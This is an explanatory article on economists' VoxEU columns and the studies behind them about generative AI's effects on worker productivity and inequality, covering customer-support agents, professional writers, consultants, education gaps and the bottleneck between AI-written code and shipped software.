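# VoxEU columns on generative AI, worker productivity and inequality

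## What VoxEU is and how its authors think about AI and work

VoxEU is a website where economists publish short articles, called columns, about their own and others' research. It belongs to the Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR), a non-profit network of economists founded in London in 1983. Since 2023 economists have written there about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, code or images on request) and its effects on workers. Some columns report experiments in which one group of workers had an AI tool and another did not. Others discuss inequality. Earlier computer technology widened pay gaps between workers, and their authors disagree about whether generative AI will narrow those gaps or widen them further.

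### CEPR and the VoxEU column

CEPR has almost 2,000 affiliated researchers at more than 330 institutions. They keep their posts at universities, central banks and international organisations, and CEPR funds some of their research and circulates the results. It moved its headquarters to Paris in October 2024. CEPR takes no institutional policy positions, so a VoxEU column represents only its authors' views.

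Richard Baldwin, a trade economist, founded VoxEU in June 2007 and edited it until the end of 2025, when Antonio Fatás of the business school INSEAD took over. By then the site had posted around 12,500 columns by about 10,500 authors, according to *Lessons from 18 years of editing VoxEU* (Baldwin 2025). The format has changed little. In its founding statement, VoxEU (2007) set a limit of 1,500 words, about twice the length of a newspaper column, and told authors they could write for trained economists and use the profession's ordinary terms. Most columns are based on a piece of research, though some draw on the author's general knowledge and experience.

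According to an older description of the site, reproduced on the *VoxEU* page of the online database LittleSis, the editor-in-chief commissions most columns directly and accepts a few unsolicited ones. Anyone proposing a column sends a few lines on its content and research basis, along with their affiliations and their degrees or experience in economics. CEPR's *Membership Brochure* (2025) also offers organisations that become partners, for 50,000 euros, the opportunity to publish at least ten columns a year. The partners at the time were BNP Paribas, Société Générale and the European Central Bank. Neither description mentions review by outside referees, which is standard at academic journals.

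A VoxEU column is usually the researchers' own summary of their findings, with an argument added. CREI, an economics research institute in Barcelona, links to VoxEU columns from its list of recent publications under the label "non-technical summary". The sister site VoxChina, whose style rules resemble VoxEU's, tells authors on its *Submissions* page to start from a current debate and cite someone else's work before their own, even when the column is based on one paper. The evidence is in the underlying paper, which may itself be a draft that no journal has yet accepted.

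A VoxEU column can leave out a good deal of the longer work it summarises. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson, three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the column *How AI can become pro-worker* (2023) to accompany a longer essay, *Can we Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). In the column they write that GitHub Copilot, an AI programming aid, "made programmers 56% faster". In the essay they make the much smaller claim that programmers with Copilot finished one assigned task about 56% faster than a control group. The three are eminent (Acemoglu and Johnson shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson), but they are summarising their own work, and twelve of the column's eighteen references are to work by at least one of them. The column is best read as a clear statement of one influential position, and it is a useful place to start because its way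 of thinking about technology and work makes the later disputes easier to follow.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Acemoglu and colleagues begin with tasks, the units of work that make up a job. An electrician, for example, runs cable through walls, fits sockets, traces faults, prepares quotes and writes up safety certificates. A new technology rarely takes over all of these tasks. It changes some of them, and the effect on the electrician's employment and pay depends on which ones it changes and how.

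The first possibility is automation, in which a machine does a task that a worker did before. If a robot runs the cable, a builder needs fewer hours of electricians' time per building. But cheaper cabling leaves customers with more money to spend elsewhere, which creates demand for other workers. The size of this offsetting effect depends on how much the machine saves. In their longer essay the authors give the example of automated customer service, where a company cuts costs by sending callers through unhelpful menus. Workers lose the task and the economy gains very little. Even highly productive automation tends to reduce the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

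How much skill the automated task required also matters. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, which develops the 2023 argument, give the example of Hollywood screenwriters. Screenwriters welcomed word processors because they saved time, but resisted AI that can draft a story, including in the 2023 Writers' Guild strike, because it threatens the work studios pay them for.

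Augmentation means that a machine helps a worker do a task better or faster without taking it over. An electrician who replaces a hand-held wire stripper with an electric one gets through more work in a day. Her pay may rise or fall, since the price of the work may drop as electricians produce more of it. If every electrician's output rises by 20% and the price of an installation falls by 10%, each electrician takes in 8% more than before (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08). If the price falls by 25% instead, each takes in 10% less (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9). The size of the price drop depends on how much extra electrical work people order once it is cheaper.

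Finally, technology can create new tasks. Fibre-optic cabling, ethernet networks and heating systems that detect whether anyone is in the room gave electricians new work that required knowledge few people had. New tasks raise both the demand for labour and the value of the new expertise. The effect is large over long periods. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940.

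But new jobs do not always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, and paid modestly for them because the necessary skills were common or quick to learn. The 2026 paper argues that expertise earns a high wage when people need it and few have it. It compares school crossing guards with air traffic controllers. Both direct traffic and keep people safe, but guards earn around $40,000 a year after one to three days' training, while controllers earn about $145,000 after years of it.

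In the same paper, the authors add a category that the 2023 column lacked, "expertise-leveling" technology, which lets less expert workers do what only experts did before. They class it as ambiguous for workers because newcomers gain access to better work, while those who already do it face more competition. The only kind of technology they call unambiguously good for workers is the kind that creates new tasks.

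The economist Joshua Gans wrote in *WTF is pro-worker AI* that after reading the 2026 paper he still did not know what pro-worker AI was. He has a point, at least about using this scheme to label products. An AI tool that suggests the likely cause of an electrical fault automates part of the diagnosis, speeds up the electrician who checks the suggestion, and lets a beginner attempt a repair that would once have gone to a veteran. Acemoglu and colleagues accept that most real technologies fall into more than one of their categories, and in the 2023 column they say that the AI tools in the early experiments both automated and augmented work. The scheme works better as a list of effects to look for than as a way of sorting tools into good and bad.

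### Why inequality grew after 1980

The 2023 column uses the framework to explain economic history, mostly American. For much of the 20th century, automation and the creation of new tasks were roughly in balance. Machines pushed more than half of the US labour force out of farming, but factories, offices and new service industries needed workers. The new jobs were often safer and better paid, and they rewarded the reading and arithmetic taught in the new public high schools.

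From around 1980, automation continued at the same pace or faster, while the creation of new tasks slowed, most of all for workers without a four-year college degree. Computers displaced these workers from offices and factories, and import competition displaced many more from factories. No equally well-paid work appeared, so many ended up in cleaning, security or food service, jobs that pay little because they require little specialised training.

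The date is approximate. The same authors' longer essay puts the turning point sometime after 1970. The column moves it to 1980 but still refers to the "ensuing five decades", which in 2023 fits only the earlier date. The discrepancy doesn't undermine the argument, which concerns a gradual slowdown. It is harder to determine how much of the damage to blame on technology and how much on trade, and the column names both without estimating the share of each.

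Computers had such unequal effects because a conventional program follows rules that a programmer has written down in advance. This makes it very good at routine tasks that repeat the same steps every time, such as bookkeeping or connecting telephone calls. People without degrees did much of this work, and computers replaced them. Lawyers and engineers, who already earned more, relied more on judgement, which nobody could write down as rules. The personal computer augmented their work by taking over some of the drudgery and leaving them the valuable part.

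Generative AI might break this pattern because it learns from examples and does not need explicit rules. It could therefore automate some of the work of educated people. The column's examples are writing advertising copy, parsing legal documents and translating. For the same reason, AI can supply know-how to people who lack it. In their essay, Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an electrician who could fix a rare fault with the right guidance, and a highly trained immigrant whose limited English keeps her from using her abilities.

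Whether AI mostly replaces people or mostly advises them depends a great deal on its reliability. Acemoglu and colleagues argued in 2026 that AI would more often be useful as a collaborator. They reasoned that a machine working alone must be right almost every time, whereas an adviser can make mistakes and still be useful, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. The argument is persuasive for tasks in which AI still makes serious errors. It weakens as those errors become rarer, and in their 2023 column they expected reliability to improve.

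Inequality would not necessarily fall if AI replaced mainly well-paid professionals. Accountants and financial analysts who lost their jobs would have to look for other work, often in lower-paid occupations, and their arrival would hold down wages there. Acemoglu and colleagues base this on studies of earlier digital automation, in which displaced workers competed with lower-paid groups and pulled down their pay. It is a reasonable guess that professionals displaced by AI would do the same, but the studies did not examine AI.

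### Exposure, adoption and compression

Economists who write about AI and jobs rely on three easily confused measures, all of which the electrician's job can illustrate. Exposure is the share of a job's tasks or skills that AI could in principle perform or speed up. AI could plausibly help with three of the electrician's five tasks (tracing faults, pricing jobs and writing certificates) but could do little about running cable or fitting sockets, so her job is 60% exposed. This figure is a judgement about what the technology can do, and it would be the same if she had never used AI. It doesn't show whether AI would replace her in those tasks or assist her.

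Adoption means actual use. She might let AI draft her certificates but not use it for anything else, perhaps because her customers want a person to quote the price or because she does not trust its diagnoses. A highly exposed occupation can have low adoption for years.

Compression means that the performance gap between weaker and stronger workers narrows. Suppose a beginner takes 180 minutes to trace a fault and a veteran takes 60. With an AI tool, the beginner takes 80 minutes and the veteran 50. Both have improved, and the gap has shrunk from 120 minutes to 30. The gap would also have shrunk if the tool had slowed the veteran down, so a finding of compression is hard to interpret without knowing how each group's performance changed.

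Much of the VoxEU discussion concerns what follows from numbers like these. One issue is whether beginners really improve most, in which kinds of work, and whether they learn anything or merely rely on the tool. Another is how much of the gain leads to more finished work. If the electrician spends two hours of a forty-hour week on certificates and AI halves that, she saves one hour, or 2.5% of her week, and she completes more installations only if she spends that hour on them. The last issue is who benefits financially. A beginner who can now trace a difficult fault might earn a veteran's rate, or the veteran's rate might fall because beginners can do the work. The employer could keep the difference or pass it on to customers through lower prices.

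## Why less-experienced workers gained most in the first experiments

In their 2023 VoxEU column, Acemoglu and colleagues cite three early studies to show that generative AI can support workers' expertise. The studies cover programmers, professionals writing business documents, and customer-support agents. In the writing and customer-support studies, the weakest workers gained most. The weaker half of a group of management consultants also gained most in another experiment, which the column does not mention. The support agents seem to have caught up by picking up habits from their best colleagues, while most of the writers simply handed in what ChatGPT wrote.

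### Customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied agents who used chat to answer small American businesses' technical questions about a large company's software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. An outside firm supplied an AI tool built on a model from OpenAI's GPT family, and the company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. During a chat, the tool suggested replies and linked to relevant technical documents. Only the agents saw the suggestions, which they could use, edit or ignore.

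The company introduced the tool in stages because only two people trained agents to use it and it had paid for a limited number of licences. Of the 5,172 agents in the data, 1,636 got the tool. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after getting it with the change over the same months among agents without it. This removes the effects of fixed differences between agents and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the tax season. The evidence is weaker than a randomised experiment would provide, because managers chose whom to train and when. But the company had also run a small pilot that assigned the tool at random, and the 22 pilot users the researchers could identify improved by similar amounts.

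Before they had the tool, agents resolved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. The tool raised that by 0.30, or 15%. Agents who had ranked in the bottom fifth resolved 36% more. Those in the top fifth resolved no more than before, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction scores fell slightly. The gains also shrank with experience, from 0.7 resolutions an hour for agents in their first month to none for those with more than a year in the job. In the 2023 version of the paper, which the VoxEU column cites, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novice and low-skilled agents at 34%.

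A gain of this size can narrow the gap between novices and experts, as an invented example shows. Suppose a novice resolves two cases an hour and an expert three. If the tool raises the novice's output by 30% and leaves the expert's unchanged, the novice resolves 2.6 cases an hour, and the expert's lead shrinks from one case an hour to 0.4. The expert now resolves about 1.15 times as many cases as the novice, down from 1.5 times.

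When both workers improve, the expert's lead can grow even as the ratio of expert to novice output falls. If the novice gains 30% and the expert 25%, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.44, but the lead grows from 1 to 1.15 cases an hour. The ratio falls whenever the novice has the larger percentage gain, but because the expert starts with 1.5 times the output, the lead shrinks only if the novice's percentage gain is more than 1.5 times the expert's.

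### What the novices learned

Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the tool passed on the habits of the best agents. Its developer trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes and whether the agent was a top performer. Good agents, for instance, often ask more questions before diagnosing a problem, which takes longer at first but keeps them from solving the wrong one. A model can learn such habits from examples. This would also explain why the best agents gained so little, since the tool was suggesting methods they already used.

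Agents who followed more of the suggestions gained more, as expected if the suggestions were what helped. On average, agents followed 38% of suggestions. The fifth who followed the fewest in their first month became 10% more productive, while the fifth who followed the most gained close to 25%. However, agents who chose to follow more suggestions may have differed in other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the early sceptics followed more suggestions over time, presumably because they found them useful. But the top agents also followed more over time, even though the quality of their work had slipped, so rising use is weak evidence that the suggestions were good for the agents using them.

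New agents also improved much faster with the tool. They started at about 1.8 resolutions an hour, and those without it took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. Agents who had the tool from the start reached that rate in two months and passed three an hour after five months. Agents who received it in their fifth month began to improve faster then. These figures alone don't show whether the agents were learning or just copying the tool's suggestions.

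Software outages offer a better test of whether agents learned from the tool, because they left agents to work without suggestions. Agents who had used the tool for only a month handled chats during an outage hardly any faster than before they had it. After three months they were clearly faster, but only if they had been following its suggestions closely, which suggests that they had learned from them. The estimates are rough, though, and the time savings appear larger during outages than when the tool was working, probably because the chats were of a different kind.

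Strong and weak agents also wrote more alike after they got the tool. The similarity between their chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, where 1 means identical in meaning. The weaker agents changed their wording more, so the gap narrowed mostly because they wrote more like the stronger agents.

Some of the gain probably had little to do with top agents' habits. The tool improved agents' English, most of all in the Philippines. It also saved more time on problems an agent had rarely met (15%) than on familiar ones (10%), and a link to the right document may have been enough to solve many of the rarer problems. The evidence that novices learned from the best agents is good but incomplete, and these data can't establish how much of the gain came from that learning.

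In their VoxEU column, Acemoglu and colleagues write that novices were "improving their performance three times faster than workers without these tools". The figure most likely comes from the paper's finding that agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool. "Three times faster" fairly describes how quickly they reached that level, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the tool tripled novices' improvement or output, when it raised their output by about a third.

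### Professional writing

Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT in January and February 2023, when it ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including managers, marketers and grant writers, and gave each two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and were allowed to use it on the second. The rest signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that signing up took both groups the same effort. Experienced people in the same occupations then graded the work without knowing who had used AI.

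ChatGPT cut the average time of 27 minutes by 40% and raised quality by 18%. People with low grades on the first task improved by one or two points on a seven-point scale. People with high grades kept them and saved about ten minutes. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it, where 1 would mean that the first grade predicted the second perfectly and 0 that it didn't help predict it.

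In Noy and Zhang's experiment, weak writers caught up with strong ones because ChatGPT had written both groups' answers, and the writers had little chance to learn anything. A third of the ChatGPT group said they had submitted its first answer unedited. Just over half said they had edited it, but they spent an average of only 3.3 minutes on the task after pasting in the text, and most of their changes were superficial. Graders also scored some unedited ChatGPT output, and the people using ChatGPT did no better.

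Acemoglu and colleagues summarise these results accurately in their column, noting that ChatGPT narrowed the quality gap without closing it. Their claim that workers in all three studies applied expertise and judgement to the AI's suggestions is less convincing. It fits the support agents, who turned down most of what the tool offered, but most of Noy and Zhang's writers applied very little of either. The writing tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well, since they required no inside knowledge of a company and no strict factual accuracy. Noy and Zhang expected smaller gains in real jobs and a larger role for the worker.

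### Management consultants

In a working paper of September 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues reported an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. According to Business Data Solutions' notes on the paper, *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), the experiment randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One task was to develop a new product and plan its launch, in 18 steps. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality.

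The economist Guy Lichtinger reports in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that quality rose by about 43% for the initially weaker consultants and 17% for the top half. The stronger group's proportional lead must therefore have shrunk. Its lead in points must also have shrunk, unless its initial score was more than two and a half times the weaker group's.

Other consultants got a business case that the researchers had designed to be one GPT-4 would get wrong. Solving it required checking a spreadsheet against interview notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants reached the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4. AI can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder, a pattern the researchers call a "jagged frontier". Someone who uses AI for the second kind of task may end up with a worse answer than they would have reached alone.

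The journal *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) from Harvard's D3 Institute, but its results come from GPT-4 as it was in 2023. The writing results come from GPT-3.5, and the customer-support tool is older still. Much more capable models have since replaced all three and may handle cases that GPT-4 got wrong, so the percentages are a poor guide to what AI would do for the same workers now.

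### People with different levels of education

These studies covered only people who had already been hired. Employers choose people of fairly similar education and ability, so the gaps that AI narrowed were between colleagues. Income inequality depends more on the gap between people with and without higher education. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) set out to measure that gap directly. It is a CEPR discussion paper, not a VoxEU column.

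The participants were 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45. The less educated group had finished high school and completed less than half of a further degree, if they had started one, while the more educated group had completed more than half. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a struggling business, such as a café, and had to read a report, work out the cause and propose a remedy. A randomly chosen half could consult an assistant built on GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

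Without AI, the more educated group scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than the less educated group. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, here among less educated participants without AI. The assistant raised the less educated group's score by 1.242 standard deviations and the more educated group's by 0.834, so the gap fell to 0.139, about a quarter of what it had been. Less educated participants with AI scored much higher than more educated participants without it.

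Differences in how the two groups used the AI may explain why some of the gap remained. In the chat logs, both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61% of the task. But the more educated participants gave more detailed instructions and were more likely to combine the AI's text with their own, while the less educated were ten percentage points more likely to paste in its whole answer.

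Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and asked everyone questions about the case they had just worked on. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.300 standard deviations among people who had never had AI, and by 0.200 among those who had used it. That difference could easily be due to chance, so there is no firm evidence that AI narrowed the gap in what people could do without it. Using AI did not leave either group worse off, and the less educated participants who had used it scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than those who had not.

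Whether people remembered anything depended heavily on effort. Among those who relied on the assistant for most of the task, people who spent longer than average on it and people who rushed scored almost equally well while they had AI. On the later questions, the slower group scored 0.732 and the faster group 0.065. People chose how long to spend, so the comparison is not randomised, and keener participants may have done better anyway.

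The questions came minutes after the task and concerned the same case, so they are weak evidence of lasting skill. The effect can be much worse over longer periods. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students and found that using AI raised homework scores by 18% but lowered closed-book exam scores by 20% within six months. The support agents, by contrast, seem to have learned from their tool, perhaps because they saw at once how a customer reacted to each suggestion, whereas a student can copy an answer without thinking further about it.

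### Where the gap did not narrow

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, ran a similar comparison in Britain in July 2023 and got a different result. They asked 1,041 working-age adults to improve a rude email, judge two opposing essays on universal basic income, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. ChatGPT improved average grades on all three tasks, but the gains differed little between people with and without degrees, or between professionals and people in other occupations. Younger people gained more than older ones. Without ChatGPT, those aged 35 or under scored the same as those over 50 or slightly higher, but with it they scored 0.3 to 0.7 points higher on a five-point scale.

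Graduates did significantly better on the difficult text in the British tasks, and ChatGPT did not shrink their advantage. Cruces and colleagues are therefore only partly right to suggest that these tasks left no education gap for AI to close.

The choice of participants may matter more. Haslberger and colleagues recruited only people who already had a ChatGPT account, about 16% of those the polling company asked in spring 2023. People without degrees who had signed up that early were probably more comfortable with technology than most. The British participants also had to explain the tasks to ChatGPT themselves, while the Argentine assistant came with the report loaded and a short tutorial, and ran on a 2025 model. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

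Another limit appeared in the essay task, which had no correct answer. It was the only one of the three tasks on which ChatGPT made grades more spread out relative to their average. Haslberger and colleagues think people needed more skill to get useful help from ChatGPT on this task.

In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) randomly gave some students in a debating competition ChatGPT to help them prepare for one-on-one debates, and the high-ability students benefited significantly more. Roldán's research brief *When generative AI increases inequality* attributes this to the live format, in which debaters can't paste in an answer and have to understand the material, remember it and use it against an opponent who says something unexpected. The experiment was small, with 142 undergraduates in law, economics or business from two Spanish institutions (Esade, *Can generative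 AI increase inequalities in the workplace?*). But the explanation fits the writing results well, since Noy and Zhang's weaker writers caught up on a task that allowed them to hand in ChatGPT's work as their own.

The gap between workers may grow when they can hand part of a job to AI. Benzell and Myers, in *Automation Experiments and Inequality*, model workers who either do a task themselves or delegate it to a machine. The effect on inequality depends partly on whether the people who are good at one task are also good at the others. Suppose Anna scores 3 for preparing a debate and 9 for speaking, while Ben scores 6 and 5. Anna leads by 12 to 11. If AI lets both of them prepare at a level of 7, she leads by 16 to 12. Anna was already ahead, but she gains more than Ben because preparation was her weak point.

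Gains can also depend on skill at using AI. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained, but the ability to get useful answers from the model and check them did. People who did this badly gained little or even did worse. Something similar may have happened in a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs that Cruces and colleagues cite. AI business advice had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but it helped entrepreneurs who had been doing well and hurt those who had been doing badly.

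## How much of the gain reaches finished output

The experiments described so far mostly timed or graded single pieces of work. A draft or a passage of code is usually only one step towards the finished product a company sells. Software is a good place to see how much of the gain remains after the later steps, because programmers adopted generative AI early and the websites where they work record almost every stage of what they do.

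### The Copilot experiment

The 56% that Acemoglu and colleagues quote in their 2023 VoxEU column comes from an experiment with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as a programmer typed. For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked 95 programmers to build a simple web server as quickly as they could. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took.

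The phrase "56% faster" understates this result. Someone who needs only 44.2% of the time works about 2.3 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.442), or 126% faster. But the estimate is rough, since the reduction in time could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 89%. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or for its owner, Microsoft.

Gains in ordinary work were much smaller. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui and colleagues combined randomised trials of 4,867 developers at three companies and found that Copilot users completed 26% more tasks. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, describes this as roughly half the earlier figure, but it is comparing a rise in output with a fall in time. Expressed as a rise in speed, the earlier gain was 126%, so 26% is about a fifth of it. The web server was a self-contained job done from scratch, whereas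 employed programmers mostly change large existing programs and spend much of the week on other things.

### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain reaches finished software. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code. Mert Demirer, who also worked on the Copilot experiment, summarises the results with Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang in a June 2026 VoxEU column, *Writing code versus shipping code*.

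Developers on GitHub save their work in batches called commits. When a piece of work is ready, they open a pull request, a proposal to add it to the project, which colleagues check before accepting. Eventually someone packages the project's code as a release, a numbered version for people to use.

Demirer and colleagues compare three generations of tools. Autocomplete, which Copilot offered in 2022, suggests the next few lines of code. Supervised agents, such as Claude Code, write and edit whole files while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents take an assignment, work on it alone and submit a pull request.

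These tools were not randomly assigned, and programmers often try a new tool at the start of a busy stretch, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the tool's effect by including work they would have done anyway. The researchers therefore matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters in the same year may have been using AI privately. They tracked each developer's output relative to that developer's own previous average, and based their main estimates on weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting had passed.

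They also ran the comparison on two products without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Developers who took up Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits. Docker itself may have raised output, so they treat 23% as the most that busy periods could have added to their results. Busy periods could therefore explain much of the 36% effect they find for autocomplete, although the 26% from the randomised trials suggests that much of that effect is real. The 109% effect of supervised agents is far too large to explain this way.

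The table shows the estimated increase at each stage.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated |

Adding the commit figures from left to right and rounding gives the VoxEU column's headline numbers: 40% for autocomplete alone, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with all three. Adding the other figures the same way gives about 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

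Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the drop, because the release figure includes nothing for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without agents, developers made about 145% more commits and 30% more releases, so the drop is still very large.

The 180% is also an average of individual percentage changes, so it doesn't mean that total commits nearly tripled. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their total commits rise only 11%, from 101 to 112.

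Releases are the weakest measure. The estimates leave out anyone who had published no release in the 11 weeks before adoption, which is most of the sample, so they miss people who shipped a first program thanks to AI. Releases also differ in size. A team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much work it puts into each one.

### The bottleneck

Demirer and colleagues think the gain shrinks because people still have to do the later steps. Suppose a team writes ten changes a week and can review twelve. If AI triples the number written to thirty, the team can still accept only twelve, so a 200% gain in writing produces a 20% gain in accepted changes.

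In practice a team has some room to adjust. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, as in the example. At one or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of reviewing. The researchers estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

Their model then gives a formula for how much of a gain passes from one stage to the next. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

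(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

In the formula, 0.75 is the weight on work arriving from the previous stage and 0.25 is the weight on human effort. The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity.

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. Putting 3.28 into the formula gives a multiplier of 1.55 for files, or 55% more files (51% measured). Repeating the calculation with each new multiplier gives 30% more commits (36% measured), 19% more pull requests (11% measured), 13% more projects (14% measured) and 9% more releases (10% measured).

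Most of the loss comes at the first step. Under the formula, even unlimited free code from AI would increase files by at most 59% and releases, the last stage, by at most 9% to 10%. On this model, a tool that only writes code had delivered almost all of its possible gain by 2022, and any further gain has to come from help with the later stages. Agents seem to provide some of that help, since supervised agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the formula's limit for a tool that only writes code.

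The authors call the model highly stylised. They fitted its two parameters to only five numbers and assumed that people don't move time from writing to reviewing, which is the obvious thing to do when a machine does the writing. If people do move their time, the ceiling is higher than the formula implies.

More direct evidence of a bottleneck comes from inside companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used the software company Jellyfish's records of engineering teams' work at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI earlier with those that adopted it later or not at all. Coding agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The increase in finished tasks and projects was small enough that it could be due to chance, and the estimates for agents rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews also took longer, reviewers wrote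 more comments and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Chen and Stratton also found no sign that the finished tasks had become bigger, which would have hidden a gain. The coding gains they found are smaller than those in the GitHub study, probably because they measure the effect on a whole firm once it adopts AI, including employees who rarely use it.

### Apps without users

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in several online stores. Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. On Google Play, a long decline in new apps stopped and partly reversed.

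Total use of new apps didn't increase. In all three stores, total downloads (ratings for Apple) of the apps released each month stayed flat or fell, counted over the apps' first three months. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The authors conclude that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit, but their data don't support a conclusion that strong. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps were poor or whether good ones went unnoticed among so many. An app built for a family or a small club can also be valuable to its few users without ever receiving ten ratings.

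All of these results come from tools that developers have since replaced. Among Claude Code's earliest users, the effect on commits jumped when a better model, Opus 4.5, arrived in November 2025, near the end of the study. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests on the site in September 2026, up from 17% in March. The review queue has presumably grown if people still review every pull request, but more of the gain may now reach users if agents have also taken over much of the reviewing and testing. Data from 2025 can't show which has happened.

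### Which programmers gain

In the three company trials of Copilot, less experienced developers gained most, as novices had in customer support. Gambacorta and colleagues found a similar pattern at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. Programmers with the company's AI tool produced over 50% more code, but the gain was clear only among junior staff.

Daniotti and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Science* in 2026. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code on GitHub and found that, as developers used more of it, output rose only among experienced developers.

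How people came to use AI may explain part of the conflict. Unlike the company trials, the *Science* study was not randomised, and developers chose when and how much to use AI. A beginner who turns to it mainly when stuck will use it most in months when little is getting done, which would hide any benefit. Juniors in a company also get defined assignments and colleagues who check their work, both of which a beginner on GitHub may lack.

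The choice of outcome matters at least as much. The Ant Group study used lines of code, which AI inflates more than any other measure. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, autocomplete raised lines of code by 228% but commits by only 36%. A junior programmer who accepts long suggestions could therefore show a large gain in lines of code and hardly any in commits, which are closer to the measure used in the *Science* study.

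Percentages can also make small gains look large. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and 62% in the most active quarter. That is roughly one extra commit a week for the least active, who had averaged 0.4, and about thirteen for the most active, who had averaged 20.7. A veteran who rarely contributes to public projects would also count as least active, so low activity doesn't necessarily mean inexperience.

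Other trials add to the doubts about a simple rule. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024) reports a randomised company trial in which AI made developers about 21% faster. Those who coded for more hours a day seemed to gain more, though that difference could be chance. Becker and colleagues found in 2025 that experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools from early that year. The company trials are good evidence that juniors gained more from autocomplete in paid work, but no comparably large randomised trial has compared juniors with seniors using agents.

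### From tasks to the economy

Bottlenecks also limit gains across a whole economy. The economist Charles Jones calculates that if AI fully automated tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, output would grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ (1 − *s*). Automating tasks worth 5% of spending perfectly and at no cost would raise output by about 5.3%. The result assumes that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

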